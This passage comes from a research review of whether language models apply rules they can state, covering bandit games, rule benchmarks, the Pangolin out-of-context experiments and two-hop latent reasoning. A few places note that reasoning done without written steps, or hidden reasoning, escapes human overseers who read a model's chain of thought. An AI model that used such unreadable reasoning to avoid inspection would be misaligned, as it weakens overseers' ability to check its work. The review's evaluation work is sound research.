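| Correct reasoning | 87% | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Correct reasoning, right button | 21% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Correct reasoning, wrong button | 66% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Conditional application rate | 24% | 41.6% | 50.3% |

The share of steps with correct reasoning and the wrong button depends on how often a model reasons correctly, as well as on how often it acts on that reasoning. Qwen's share was one eighth of Gemma's, but Qwen's reasoning was seldom correct, so it had far fewer chances to fail this way. The same problem affects the comparison before and after training. PaperGuide-7B left correct reasoning unused in slightly more steps than the original model did, yet its conditional application rate was almost nine points higher. Training narrowed the gap between reasoning and action only when measured by the conditional rate, and that comparison uses roughly 440 steps for one model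 and 530 for the other.

Gemma and Qwen aren't comparable even on the conditional rates. Qwen had three buttons and could soon try them all, and once it had, it could no longer make the greedy mistake that dominated Gemma's games. Guessing also finds the right button a third of the time, so Qwen's 41.6% is only modestly better than chance. Each rate also covers only the steps on which that model calculated correctly, which for Qwen may have been the easy ones.

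Qwen's 13.7% for correct reasoning is suspiciously low, since guessing which button has the highest value would succeed about a third of the time. The prompt may be partly responsible, because its formula multiplies the bonus by a coefficient *c* that it describes only as positive. In the earlier example with only red, blue and green, green has the highest value if *c* is √2, but red does if *c* is 0.1. A model could therefore choose its own *c*, calculate perfectly and still be marked wrong. Gemma's prompt left the formula open too, but this matters less for the greedy presses, because every common version of UCB puts untried buttons first.

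### Joint counts in a market game

The bandit studies report how often correct reasoning and correct action occurred together. *Scaffolding the Strategist* does not report this, but readers can calculate it from the paper's table for all five conditions. This is the market study that listed a gap of 14.8% for GPT-5-mini alongside two equal totals.

The study uses Harold Hotelling's classic economic model, in which firms choose locations and prices, and customers weigh price against distance. In one question, the AI model runs a café and sees only its own location, price and market share over six days. It has to infer its rival's location and price, then decide what to do next. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied it.

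Three questions of this kind, each with three wordings and three repetitions, give 27 answers per condition. The study doesn't formally define the gap, so we have to check possible definitions against the table. The definition that fits is the number of "states only" answers, which identify the right principle but don't carry it out, and it is arithmetically possible in every column. Three other definitions fail for GPT-5-mini with no special instructions, where 10 answers identified the right principle, 5 carried it out, and the gap was 8. The difference between the totals is only 5. The number of answers with exactly one of the two right must be odd when the totals are 10 and 5. The number that applied a principle without stating it can be at most 5.

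The other cells follow from this number and the two totals by subtraction.

| GPT-5-mini, 27 answers each | No special instructions | Commit to principles | Check for contradictions | Separate principles from decisions | Argue against own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and applies | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| States only | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Applies only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | 14 | 16 | 22 | 16 | 19 |
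| Conditional application rate | 20% | 11% | 50% | 43% | 0% |

The equal totals come from the condition that separates principles from decisions. The model had to write general principles, derive predictions that cited them, and only then draw a conclusion, so its own principles were in context when it decided. It still failed to carry out 4 of the 7 principles it got right, and 4 of its 7 correct executions came without a correct principle. Separation may have helped, since the conditional application rate rose to 43% from 20% without special instructions, but those rates are only 3 of 7 and 2 of 10. The check for contradictions has the highest rate, 50%, only because the model stated just 4 correct principles and applied 2 of them.

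### Finding the right rules among hundreds

In the bandit game, the researchers told the model which rule to follow. Two benchmarks from August 2026 also test whether the model can find the rules it needs in a large collection.

For RuleWeaver, Yu and colleagues extracted simple if-then rules from sources such as government reports, how-to guides and contracts. They used AI models to add conditions, exceptions and priorities. In the main test, a model reads 200 of these rules and a scenario that depends on five of them. It answers a question about the scenario and cites the rules it used. There are 96 scenarios and three scores:

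- Recall is the share of the five needed rules that the model cites.
- Precision is the share of its cited rules that it applies correctly.
- The rubric score gives up to 100 points for the whole answer, including the intermediate reasoning and the final conclusion.

When all five rules came from the same source, GPT-5.5 had the best rubric score of the 11 models, at 53.8. Its recall was 69.2% and its precision was 74.6%. When the rules came from different sources, average recall across the models fell by 11.9 points, while precision rose by 2.4 points. Mixing the sources made it harder for models to find the right rules, but not to apply the ones they cited.

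About 290 of the 1,056 answers cited every needed rule, and 65.6% of these were still counted as misapplying a cited rule. That figure probably includes some errors in selecting rules, because precision divides by all the rules a model cites, while the reference answer uses only the needed ones. An answer that cites all five needed rules and an irrelevant sixth would apparently count as an application error.

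Removing the irrelevant rules from the prompt gives better evidence. With only the needed rules in the prompt, MiniMax-M2.7's rubric score rose from 25.4 to 40.5, still about 60 points short of the maximum of 100. The model cited only 84.8% of those rules, even with no others to choose from. Long chains of reasoning were a major difficulty. In the main test, scores averaged 68.1 for scenarios with two steps in sequence, 40.0 for three and 31.2 for four.

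These scores probably understate what the models can do, because Yu and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. The rubric also awards points for matching a reference chain of reasoning, so a model that reaches the right decision by different reasoning can lose points.

The rules in the other benchmark, RuleWorld, are simpler but strange. Under one rule, if X is happy, X will go to the forest, and under another, entering a forest sets X on fire. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, made the rules strange so that models could not rely on common sense. Some questions need one rule, some need several independent rules, and some need a chain of rules, where each conclusion triggers the next rule.

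With 1,000 rules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 77.6% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72.8%. Chains were much harder: Claude got 51% of them right when the rules were in logical notation and 64% when they were in ordinary English, while GPT-5.5 got 35% and 47%.

The researchers also gave three other models, including GPT-5.1, only the rules each question needed, and these models scored between 74% and 90%. With 1,000 rules in the prompt, the same models scored between 46% and 67% when all eleven kinds of question have equal weight. Much of the difficulty in RuleWorld therefore comes from finding the rules, whereas MiniMax-M2.7 lost most of its RuleWeaver points even without irrelevant rules. A likely reason is that RuleWorld rules are easy to carry out once found, while a RuleWeaver rule may have several conditions and an exception.

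RuleWorld also scores retrieval separately. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a trained mechanism for looking up rules as it reasons. With 10,000 rules available, it ranked the needed rules first 88.3% of the time but answered only 57.0% of the questions correctly. Retrieval errors, rather than misapplied rules, could explain much of the difference, because the retrieval score is an average over steps and an answer is right only if every step is. If each lookup succeeds 88.3% of the time, independently of the others, four in a row will all succeed only 61% of the time.

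### Correct beliefs, bad moves

A model can also misuse correct information about its situation. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and if it moved into a wall, it stayed where it was. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction anyway.

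The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, so they could track how its preferred move changed. In 161 instances, the preference changed from a good move to a worse one. In 66 of these, all six of the model's reports about its current situation stayed correct, so errors in those reports can't explain those changes. But the researchers collected the reports by asking directly about facts such as whether a neighboring cell was a wall. Like the knowledge questions in Jullien and colleagues' clinical test, these questions point to the relevant fact, which the model has to identify on its own when choosing a move.

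Okcu and colleagues also measured the gap between the model's beliefs and its actions. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap is the difference in value between the best move given those beliefs and the move the model made. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after reasoning, although the decoded beliefs were less precise after reasoning.

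This gap is harder to interpret than a conditional application rate. Because the values are fitted to the model's own moves, a consistent bad habit can look like a preference and not show up in the gap. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions. In new situations, the fitted values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves.

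Another of their experiments helps to interpret Gemma's choice of the green button. The researchers combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, then made the model choose a move. On average, it gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that map. Adding one sentence that declared the second-choice move correct also usually changed the choice, and did so in 62.5% of cases where the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%. In this model, the written reasoning strongly influences the action. If the same is true of Gemma, it had probably already made its mistake when it wrote that green had the highest value.

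## Chatbots described in training but never demonstrated

Unlike the bandit games, the Pangolin experiments kept the rule out of the prompt, so the model had to recall it from training. Berglund and colleagues also made sure the training texts contained no examples of the tested chatbots answering questions. If the texts had included Pangolin's German replies, a model could have passed the test by imitating them. Without such examples, a German answer is evidence of transfer, meaning that training on statements of the rule changed how the model answered questions that required applying it.

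The researchers tested seven chatbots with 100 questions each and averaged the seven scores. In their usual test prompt, they told the model which question Pangolin had received, then wrote "Pangolin:" for the model to continue from.

### Repeated sentences and paraphrases

In Experiment 1a, Berglund and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model, GPT-3-175B, on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. It then scored at most 6% on the application questions, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. That is plausible, because a 28-point error on one of the seven equally weighted tasks would raise the average by 4 points. The model did better after one pass through the texts than after five, so further repetition didn't help.

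In Experiment 1b, the researchers replaced the copies with paraphrases. They wrote five versions of each description by hand, had ChatGPT expand these to 300, and checked that none showed the chatbot doing its task. One paraphrase was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". After training on these paraphrases, GPT-3-175B scored 17%.

The improvement came from the variety of the texts rather than their number. In another comparison, the researchers kept the number of training texts fixed and varied only the share of paraphrases. With no paraphrases, the model scored about 0%, even though the texts included examples of other chatbots at work. When a tenth of the descriptions were paraphrases, it scored clearly above the 2% baseline.

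A low application score can therefore reflect how the experimenters taught the rule. Someone who had stopped after Experiment 1a might have concluded that GPT-3 could not act on a rule it knew only from a description. We don't know whether the model in Experiment 1a could have stated the rules if asked in new wording, since the published result is an application score.

Nobody has established why the paraphrases help. In an online discussion of the paper, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues said they had not tested whether the benefit comes from variety in general or from a few especially useful sentences. They guessed that repeating the best 20 or so would work better than using all 300.

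In *Some Quick Follow-Up Experiments to "Taken out of context"*, Miles had GPT-4 paraphrase the descriptions in more varied forms, including reports and poems, and then fine-tuned a slightly later version of GPT-3 on them. Accuracy on Aardvark's calling codes rose by 70 percentage points, and German replies as Pangolin rose from 0% to 20%. Two other tasks improved by about 8 points, and the rest did not improve. Adding more paraphrases had no further effect.

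Berglund and colleagues also tried adding demonstrations of three chatbots that were not in the test, with 50 examples for each. One of these chatbots replied in French. A model could learn from these examples that a chatbot's description predicts its behavior, without seeing any of the seven tested tasks demonstrated. With both the paraphrases and the demonstrations, GPT-3-175B averaged about 36%. The researchers also mixed in ordinary web text to make the training data more realistic, and scores fell only modestly even when web text made up 80% of the data.

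The wording of the test prompt mattered as much as the training texts. Across seven prompt formats, GPT-3-175B's average score ranged from 5% to 42%. In one format, the researchers added a worked example from another chatbot as a hint that the model should act on the descriptions, and the score fell from 34% to 8%.

### Was the comparison with recall fair?

Berglund and colleagues measured recall with 50 prompts that were absent from the training texts and checked the answers for keywords. With enough paraphrases, even the smallest models scored almost perfectly. On the application questions, small models gained less from additional paraphrases, and larger models did better. The researchers concluded that recalling a description is easier than acting on it.

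Because recall was nearly perfect, the conditional application rate must be close to the plain application score, which is about 36% for GPT-3-175B.

But the recall test was much easier to pass. The researchers discarded any generated paraphrase that lacked certain required phrases, such as "German", so Pangolin's name and the word "German" probably appeared together in hundreds of training texts. A model that had learned only this association could write "Pangolin translates German novels" and pass a check for the keyword "German".

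To answer the application questions, the model also had to treat the prompt as a cue to act on the description, have the necessary skill or knowledge, and reply in a form that the scoring method accepted. Some of the improvement with size came from greater general ability, since the smaller models did worse at the tasks even with the description in the prompt.

A more sensitive application test would compare the probability of a German reply from a model trained on the Pangolin descriptions with that from a model trained without them. It could detect an effect of the rule too weak to change the model's answer.

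### Seven very different tasks

The table shows results for GPT-3-175B after training on both paraphrases and demonstrations of other chatbots. The scores range from zero to 100% and average 36%.

| Chatbot | Rule | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Replies to everything with one fixed phrase | The phrase appears | 1.0 |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | The expected word or a synonym appears | 0.7 |
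| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | The right number appears | 0.6 |
| Narwhal | Judges whether a text is positive or negative | The right word appears without the other | 0.1 |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | The reply starts with the name or has it in quotation marks | 0.1 |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | A language detector identifies German | 0.0 |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | ChatGPT judges the answer to be false | 0.0 |

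A description of Quokka's rule contains the exact words of its fixed reply, "I am helpful, harmless, and honest", so a model can pass by reciting what it memorized. Asking the model to apply the rule is then hardly different from asking it to restate the rule. One commenter in the online discussion argued that the small models were probably just associating Quokka's name with the phrase. The researchers could have tested this by checking how often the same model gave the phrase when the prompt named a different chatbot.

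Removing Quokka lowers GPT-3-175B's average score from 36% (a total of 2.5 over seven tasks) to 25% (1.5 over six). The next table repeats this calculation for all six models, using the published scores for each task. The GPT-3 averages are approximate because the paper rounds those scores to one decimal place.

| Model | All seven tasks | Without Quokka |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada (smallest) | 10% | 2% |
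| GPT-3 babbage | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-3 curie | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-3-175B | 36% | 25% |
| LLaMA-7B | 22% | 13% |
| LLaMA-13B | 23% | 11% |

Without Quokka, the two smallest GPT-3 models score about the same as GPT-3-175B did before any fine-tuning. Almost all of their apparent success came from that task, which a model can pass by recitation. The smaller LLaMA model is now slightly ahead of the larger one. The two larger GPT-3 models still do much better than the two smaller ones, so GPT-3's improvement with size does not depend entirely on Quokka.

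Berglund and colleagues answered the commenter by pointing to a replication with different tasks and no fixed phrase. Accuracy again rose with model size, and babbage did better than ada. They had first removed tasks that curie did badly when the instructions were in the prompt, so fewer failures were due to inability. But they also chose to demonstrate the two tasks that raised the scores most, so the replication is better evidence that accuracy rises with size than of how high accuracy is.

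The 17% that GPT-3-175B scored with paraphrases alone needs similar caution, because Quokka could account for most of it. A perfect score on Quokka would by itself add 14 points to the average, and the published breakdown by task covers only the version with demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

Raccoon and Aardvark provide better evidence of transfer. The sentence "Aardvark gives the calling code" doesn't contain the code for Australia, so the model has to combine the rule with something it already knew. GPT-3-175B did this for more than half of the questions. In his own tests, however, Miles found that the average halved under stricter scoring that excluded replies naming the task before giving the answer.

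The low scores are harder to interpret. Narwhal has only two possible verdicts, so a model that picked one at random would score about 50% if the texts were evenly split. GPT-3-175B scored 10%, which suggests that it usually gave no clear verdict. LLaMA-13B scored 35%, the best result on this task, but a model could reach that by guessing in 70% of its replies and giving no clear verdict in the rest.

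Kakapo's score depends partly on the scoring method. A reply such as "The name is Sarah" would count as wrong because it neither begins with the name nor puts it in quotation marks. The equivalent reply from Aardvark, "The calling code is +61", would count as right.

GPT-3-175B scored 0.0 on Pangolin, the paper's main example. In Experiment 1c, a harder version of the test, GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German when given one particular prompt, so an inability to write German can't explain the score. There is also no sign that the model had forgotten the description. This is a "states only" result in which the model apparently had both the rule and the skill, but the usual prompt didn't lead it to use them.

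### A reward for answering in German

Experiment 3 had a proper control model. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B on descriptions of ten chatbots, including Pangolin, and on demonstrations of two chatbots other than Pangolin. They fine-tuned the control model on the same texts without the 300 descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than a tenth of the training data.

They then trained both models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, a formula scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Each prompt asked in English how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The formula was:

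reward = sentiment + 10 × German

Sentiment is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how positive the review is. German is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. A review in English therefore earns at most 1 point, while any review in German earns at least 10. The prompt didn't mention German, so a model could discover the bonus only by happening to write in German.

The researchers ran this training 50 times for each version. The control model learned to write more positive reviews and leveled off at a reward of about 0.95, but never found the bonus. The model trained on descriptions of Pangolin was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward was 9.16. The German bonus accounts for 8.8 points of that reward, which leaves only about 0.36 for positive sentiment.

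Both models had Pangolin's name in their prompts, received the same rewards, and were trained on text about chatbots that speak other languages. The control model still didn't speak German, so the descriptions of Pangolin must be why the other model did.

But the control doesn't show that the model understood the descriptions as a rule. The descriptions put the words "Pangolin" and "German" together hundreds of times, and this alone might have made a German reply a little more likely. A second control model could have been trained on sentences with the same words but a different meaning, such as "Pangolin never answers in German" or "Pangolin's designers are German". If that model had also found the bonus, association would be the simpler explanation.

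The 88% also doesn't measure how well the model applied the description, because reinforcement learning can make a rare reply common. Each German review earns a large reward, which makes the next one more likely. In Experiment 1b, LLaMA-7B had already answered 9% of Pangolin's questions in German, although with a different prompt and slightly different training.

Reinforcement learning might reveal even a much weaker tendency. In Experiment 3, the researchers described Narwhal as a Spanish speaker but gave no demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, the model replied in Spanish as Narwhal only 0.01% of the time, so a test of 100 questions would have about a 1% chance of catching even one Spanish reply. Because reinforcement learning uses far more replies, it can reveal an effect of a description that an ordinary application test would miss, though it doesn't measure how strong the effect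 was at the start.

After the reward training, the model also wrote more German when the prompt named other chatbots. The main text presents this as a general tendency to answer in German whichever chatbot the prompt names, but in the appendix the increase is about ten times smaller for the French-speaking chatbot than for Pangolin, and smaller still for Narwhal. By this stage, a German reply from Pangolin is poor evidence that the model is using the description, because the model has practiced that reply extensively.

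### Unfamiliar tasks and newer models

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were already familiar to GPT-3. In its original training, the model had learned to write German and give calling codes, so it only had to learn from the descriptions which skill to use. A rule for a task never demonstrated in the training texts would be a harder test.

Miles tried six less familiar tasks. One invented chatbot, Octopus, gives the shape of an object if the user writes in capitals and its color otherwise. Another, Lizard, gives the month of a holiday. His larger model outperformed a model that hadn't read the descriptions on only two tasks: naming the month of a holiday and replying with a much bigger number, probably the easiest of the six. The smaller curie model showed no improvement on any task. This suggests that descriptions work less well for unfamiliar tasks, though the new tasks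 may also have been harder in other ways.

The training data was also small and artificial, and Berglund and colleagues don't know which way this affects the results. A larger, more varied dataset could make a description harder to retrieve, or it could give the model more knowledge to connect the description with.

All of these models are long out of date, and Evans describes GPT-3 as much weaker than recent models at reasoning that combines several facts. Miles found no improvement with GPT-3.5, the next generation, but thought adjusting the training might have helped.

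Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reused Pangolin and Albatross with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They reversed the application question by showing the model German replies and asking for its name and behavior. After fine-tuning on descriptions alone, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time when it had seen one or more German replies and 49% of the time when it had seen none, so the replies account for only part of the 84%. The method failed for the other two chatbots and for GPT-4o mini.

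Their other experiment resembles Experiment 3. They invented Axolotl, a chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels, and trained models on replies with a gradually increasing share of such words. GPT-4o models that had read Axolotl's description reached 50% after four rounds, while models that hadn't read it needed seven. The description made no significant difference for GPT-4o mini.

This control is weaker than the one in Experiment 3 because the comparison model wasn't trained on descriptions of any chatbot. Some of the faster learning could therefore come from the extra fine-tuning itself. Imran and colleagues report that this fine-tuning made replies shorter, with unknown effects on the results. A better control model would have been trained on the descriptions of Pangolin and Albatross but not Axolotl's.

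GPT-4o's answers about itself also diverged from its behavior. It called itself Axolotl most often after two rounds of training. From the sixth round on, it did so less often than before the first round, even though it was using far more words that begin with vowels. Imran and colleagues suggest that the later training may have caused it to forget the descriptions. If so, the description helped the model learn the habit, and the model kept the habit after it could no longer name the chatbot that had it.

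Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a related effect with newer models and broader rules. They trained models on machine-written documents about a Model Spec, a description of how a model should behave, before giving them examples of good behavior. Two models given identical examples could still adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specs.

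## Hints in the prompt and in the answer that give the rule away

A leak can give away all or part of a rule. The table shows four places where a leak can occur, using Aardvark, the chatbot that gives calling codes, as the example.

| Where the hint is | Example | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt names the rule's subject | "How would Aardvark reply to: Australia?" | Work out which chatbot's rule is relevant |
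| The question repeats the training text | "Aardvark gives the international calling..." | Recall the rule in unfamiliar wording |
| The prompt includes worked examples | "Aardvark's reply to France is +33" | Recall the rule at all |
| The model's reply starts by naming the task | "The calling code is +61" | Go straight from the question to the answer |

The chatbot's name, Aardvark, is the mildest of these hints. It doesn't state the rule, and nobody could pass a test that didn't refer to Aardvark in some way. But the name appears with the task in hundreds of training texts, so the name alone makes the model more likely to write "calling code".

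Repeated wording matters because models can be bad at recalling a fact when its parts come in a different order. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014". When they prompted it with "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called", it did not produce his name. A question that asks a model to restate what it learned in the order of the training text can therefore make its knowledge look more flexible than it is.

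A familiar prompt format helps less reliably. In one format used in the chatbot experiments, the chatbot writes down what it has to do before replying, as it does in the training demonstrations. GPT-3-175B scored higher with this format than with the usual one (42% against 37%), but the smaller curie model scored lower (20% against 29%).

Worked examples can reveal the whole rule or only the form of the answer. An example of the chatbot Aardvark replying "+33" to "France" gives away the rule, while an example from another chatbot shows only what a reply looks like.

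### When the reply states the task first

Experimenters have the least control over hints that the model writes in its own reply. Berglund and colleagues wanted to measure what models can do without written reasoning, partly because human overseers can read it and step in. The tasks allowed free-form replies, so they couldn't prevent the models from writing out their reasoning. They therefore read ten replies per chatbot for each prompt that wasn't meant to produce reasoning, and found none in which the model reasoned before answering.

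Ten replies is a small sample. If a model recited the rule in 10% of its replies as Aardvark, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten contained it. Deciding what counts as reasoning is a bigger problem.

Miles, who ran the follow-up experiments described earlier, is Miles Turpin, according to *Exploring out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) fine-tuning in LLMs*. He compared three ways in which a model could reply to "Australia" as Aardvark:

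- It writes that Aardvark gives the calling code, then writes "+61".
- It writes "The calling code is +61".
- It writes only "+61".

The original scoring treated "The calling code is +61" as an answer without reasoning. Turpin argued that this is effectively the same as reciting the rule first. To begin that sentence, the model only has to associate Aardvark with the words "calling code". Once those words are in the reply, it needs only ordinary knowledge about Australia to finish. To start with "+61", the model has to connect the chatbot, the task and the country before it writes anything.

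When Turpin counted only replies like "+61", average accuracy fell from 34% to 17%. So about half of the apparent successes were replies that named the task or otherwise broke the stricter standard. The model may have been able to answer without the extra words but had no reason to think that a full sentence was wrong.

Turpin tested this by adding examples of short, direct replies to the prompt, and accuracy returned to roughly its earlier level. He concluded that the model could plausibly have answered directly all along, but the earlier prompt hadn't made clear which format he wanted. He also made other changes, including removing the reasoning from the training demonstrations, so the new prompt may not explain all of the recovery.

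The examples may also have revealed some of the rules. The prompt Turpin prints shows Raccoon replying "Off" to "on" and Quokka giving its fixed phrase, and both chatbots were among the seven in the original test. If he used this prompt for all seven and weighted them equally, those two could have added up to 29 points to the average, more than the 17 points he recovered. Examples from untested chatbots would have shown the format without this risk.

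Even without a leak, the format can change the result as much as the strict scoring did. Turpin's average ranged from 32% to 50% across several formats. He recommended using several formats in each evaluation so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice. Training on a variety of formats lowered his average from 40% to 32%, so it did not solve the problem.

Examples can also lower a model's score. When Berglund and colleagues added a worked example from another chatbot to a prompt written as Python code, GPT-3-175B's score fell from 19% to 5%. They saw a similar fall in another format. They don't explain why, but the model may have copied the example's task instead of looking for the right one.

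### Replacing the chatbot's name with an alias

In Experiment 1c, Berglund and colleagues removed the chatbot's name from the prompt. They gave each chatbot two aliases. Pangolin's were "Latent's AI assistant" and "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". For each chatbot, they added 200 training texts that linked its name to its aliases but never mentioned its task. The texts describing the task never mentioned the aliases.

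A prompt could then ask how the assistant with a 64k context window would reply to a question about the weather. To answer in German, the model had to connect two facts from different texts:

1. The assistant with a 64k context window is Pangolin.
2. Pangolin answers in German.

The prompt shared no keywords with the text describing the task, so a direct association between the prompt and German could not explain a correct reply.

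The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged only 9% across the seven chatbots. A score of 63% on one chatbot and zero on the other six would give the same average. When the researchers used GPT-3 to compare prompt formats, it scored so much higher on the German task than on the others that they also reported the averages without that task. Most of the remaining scores were close to zero.

With one format, GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German, and Berglund and colleagues argue that this can't be explained without out-of-context reasoning. The result is suggestive, but the training also included demonstrations in which the model identified a French-speaking chatbot from its alias, recalled that it spoke French and replied in French. A model could have learned from these that assistants with aliases tend to reply in foreign languages, and then picked German because it appeared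 so often in the training texts.

A simple control would be to give the model the same prompt with another chatbot's alias. If it still replied in German, its choice of language didn't depend on the alias.

An alias also makes the model retrieve an additional fact, so the drop from about 36% with names to 9% with aliases (for the best model in each test) can't be read as the effect of removing a hint. If the model can't say which chatbot has a 64k context window, its failure to answer in German doesn't show whether it can use the Pangolin rule. The experiment should ask the model to state the link between the alias and the name, as well as the rule.

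### Shortcuts through two-step questions

Even when the prompt names Aardvark, the model needs two steps, from Aardvark to calling codes and then to Australia's code. Researchers have studied two-step questions more thoroughly with ordinary facts, and their main difficulty has been ruling out shortcuts.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of the country where the film director Akira Kurosawa was born. The model is meant to get from Kurosawa to Japan, and then from Japan to Tokyo. But many texts mention Kurosawa and Tokyo together, so a model could answer correctly without using the fact about Japan. It could also have memorized the answer to the whole question, or guessed a capital that is often the right answer.

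Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked inside models for evidence of the intermediate step in prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first tested whether mentioning the song increased the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, and then whether stronger recall made the model use what it knew about his mother more consistently.

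For some types of question, signs of both steps appeared in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but showed no clear improvement at the second.

This is better evidence than a correct answer alone, but the facts were real, so the models could have seen the first and last items together in training. Later work tried to remove questions with such shortcuts. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), memorized answers can explain much, but not all, of the success that earlier studies observed. They add that filtering is difficult because the original training data is so large.

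Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing people. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked it who created her favorite language. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala, but it couldn't have read a text that connected him with an invented person.

Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered about 20% of the two-step questions. If all of these correct answers involved real facts it could recall, it combined the two facts in about 31% of the cases where it knew both (20/65). When both facts were invented and came from separate training documents, accuracy was no better than chance.

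Balesni and colleagues consider the 20% definitive evidence that the model can combine facts internally, since shortcuts could not produce it. One of their invented facts raises a small doubt, because it gives Finland as the birthplace of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. The surname doesn't help a model guess her favorite programming language, but if many names in the birthplace set contained such clues, a model could guess some answers without having learned the invented facts. Testing the model before training would show how many it could guess.

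Balesni and colleagues' results also show that a shortcut can form during the experiment. The model did better than chance on questions linking two invented facts when both facts appeared in the same training document. They count this as latent reasoning too, but suggest that the shared document teaches the model to predict the last item directly from the first, which would make the intermediate fact unnecessary. Experimenters who teach a rule should therefore keep its description separate from anything that looks like the answer to a test question.

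### Newer models and immediate answers

Newer models are much better at two-step questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses questions about real facts that are unlikely to appear together. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. He did the same for the intermediate steps. He also avoided descriptions that are almost names, such as "the 17th US president", because a model may treat this phrase as another way of writing "Andrew Johnson". The questions were fair, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and it got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing.

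In the main test, an answer counted only if it came immediately or after one of a few generic openings such as "Answer:". The table also shows the effect of adding filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
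| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler contains no information about the question, so it isn't a leak. It helps because the model can do more computation before answering. Written reasoning also provides this extra computation, and it puts the intermediate answer into the context. If a model applies a rule better with written reasoning, an experimenter can use filler to estimate how much of the improvement comes from computation alone.

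The results also depend on how familiar the facts are. On questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score with filler rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions.

Measuring immediate answers is harder with models that reason by default. Greenblatt couldn't switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so he started its reply for it, limited replies to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning might still have gone unreported, but he put the chance that this greatly inflated the results at slightly under 10%. Gemini's poor performance on four-step questions supports this estimate, since unreported reasoning should have helped there too.

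An experiment that checks only the visible reply could miss this problem, because a current model might write out the Aardvark rule in hidden reasoning and then reply "+61", which would pass even Turpin's strict scoring.

### Symbols the model has never seen

Familiar words can carry hints even when the facts are new, as the surname Virtanen does. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, avoided this by adding new symbols to two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave the symbols random embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens, and trained only those embeddings.

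One test concerned the rule that if *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then *a* < *c*. The researchers trained the embeddings of ten new symbols, here called s1 to s10, on questions about neighbors, such as whether s1 < s2 and whether s2 < s3. They then asked about pairs that were further apart, such as s1 and s5. The prompt didn't include the training statements, so the model could not read the order from it.

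When trained only on true statements about neighbors, Llama got 97% to 99% of these questions right, but every test statement was also true. Its accuracy on false statements that reversed the order, such as s2 < s1, was 1%. The model had apparently learned to accept every statement about the new symbols.

The researchers then added false statements to the training data. Llama's accuracy on the same kind of question ranged from 55% to 90% and was highest for symbols that were far apart. We would expect the opposite if the model worked through the chain one step at a time, because distant symbols require more steps. The trained embeddings formed a pattern like the one for ordinary numbers, so Shaki and colleagues suggest that the model makes a rough comparison of positions, which is easier for distant symbols.

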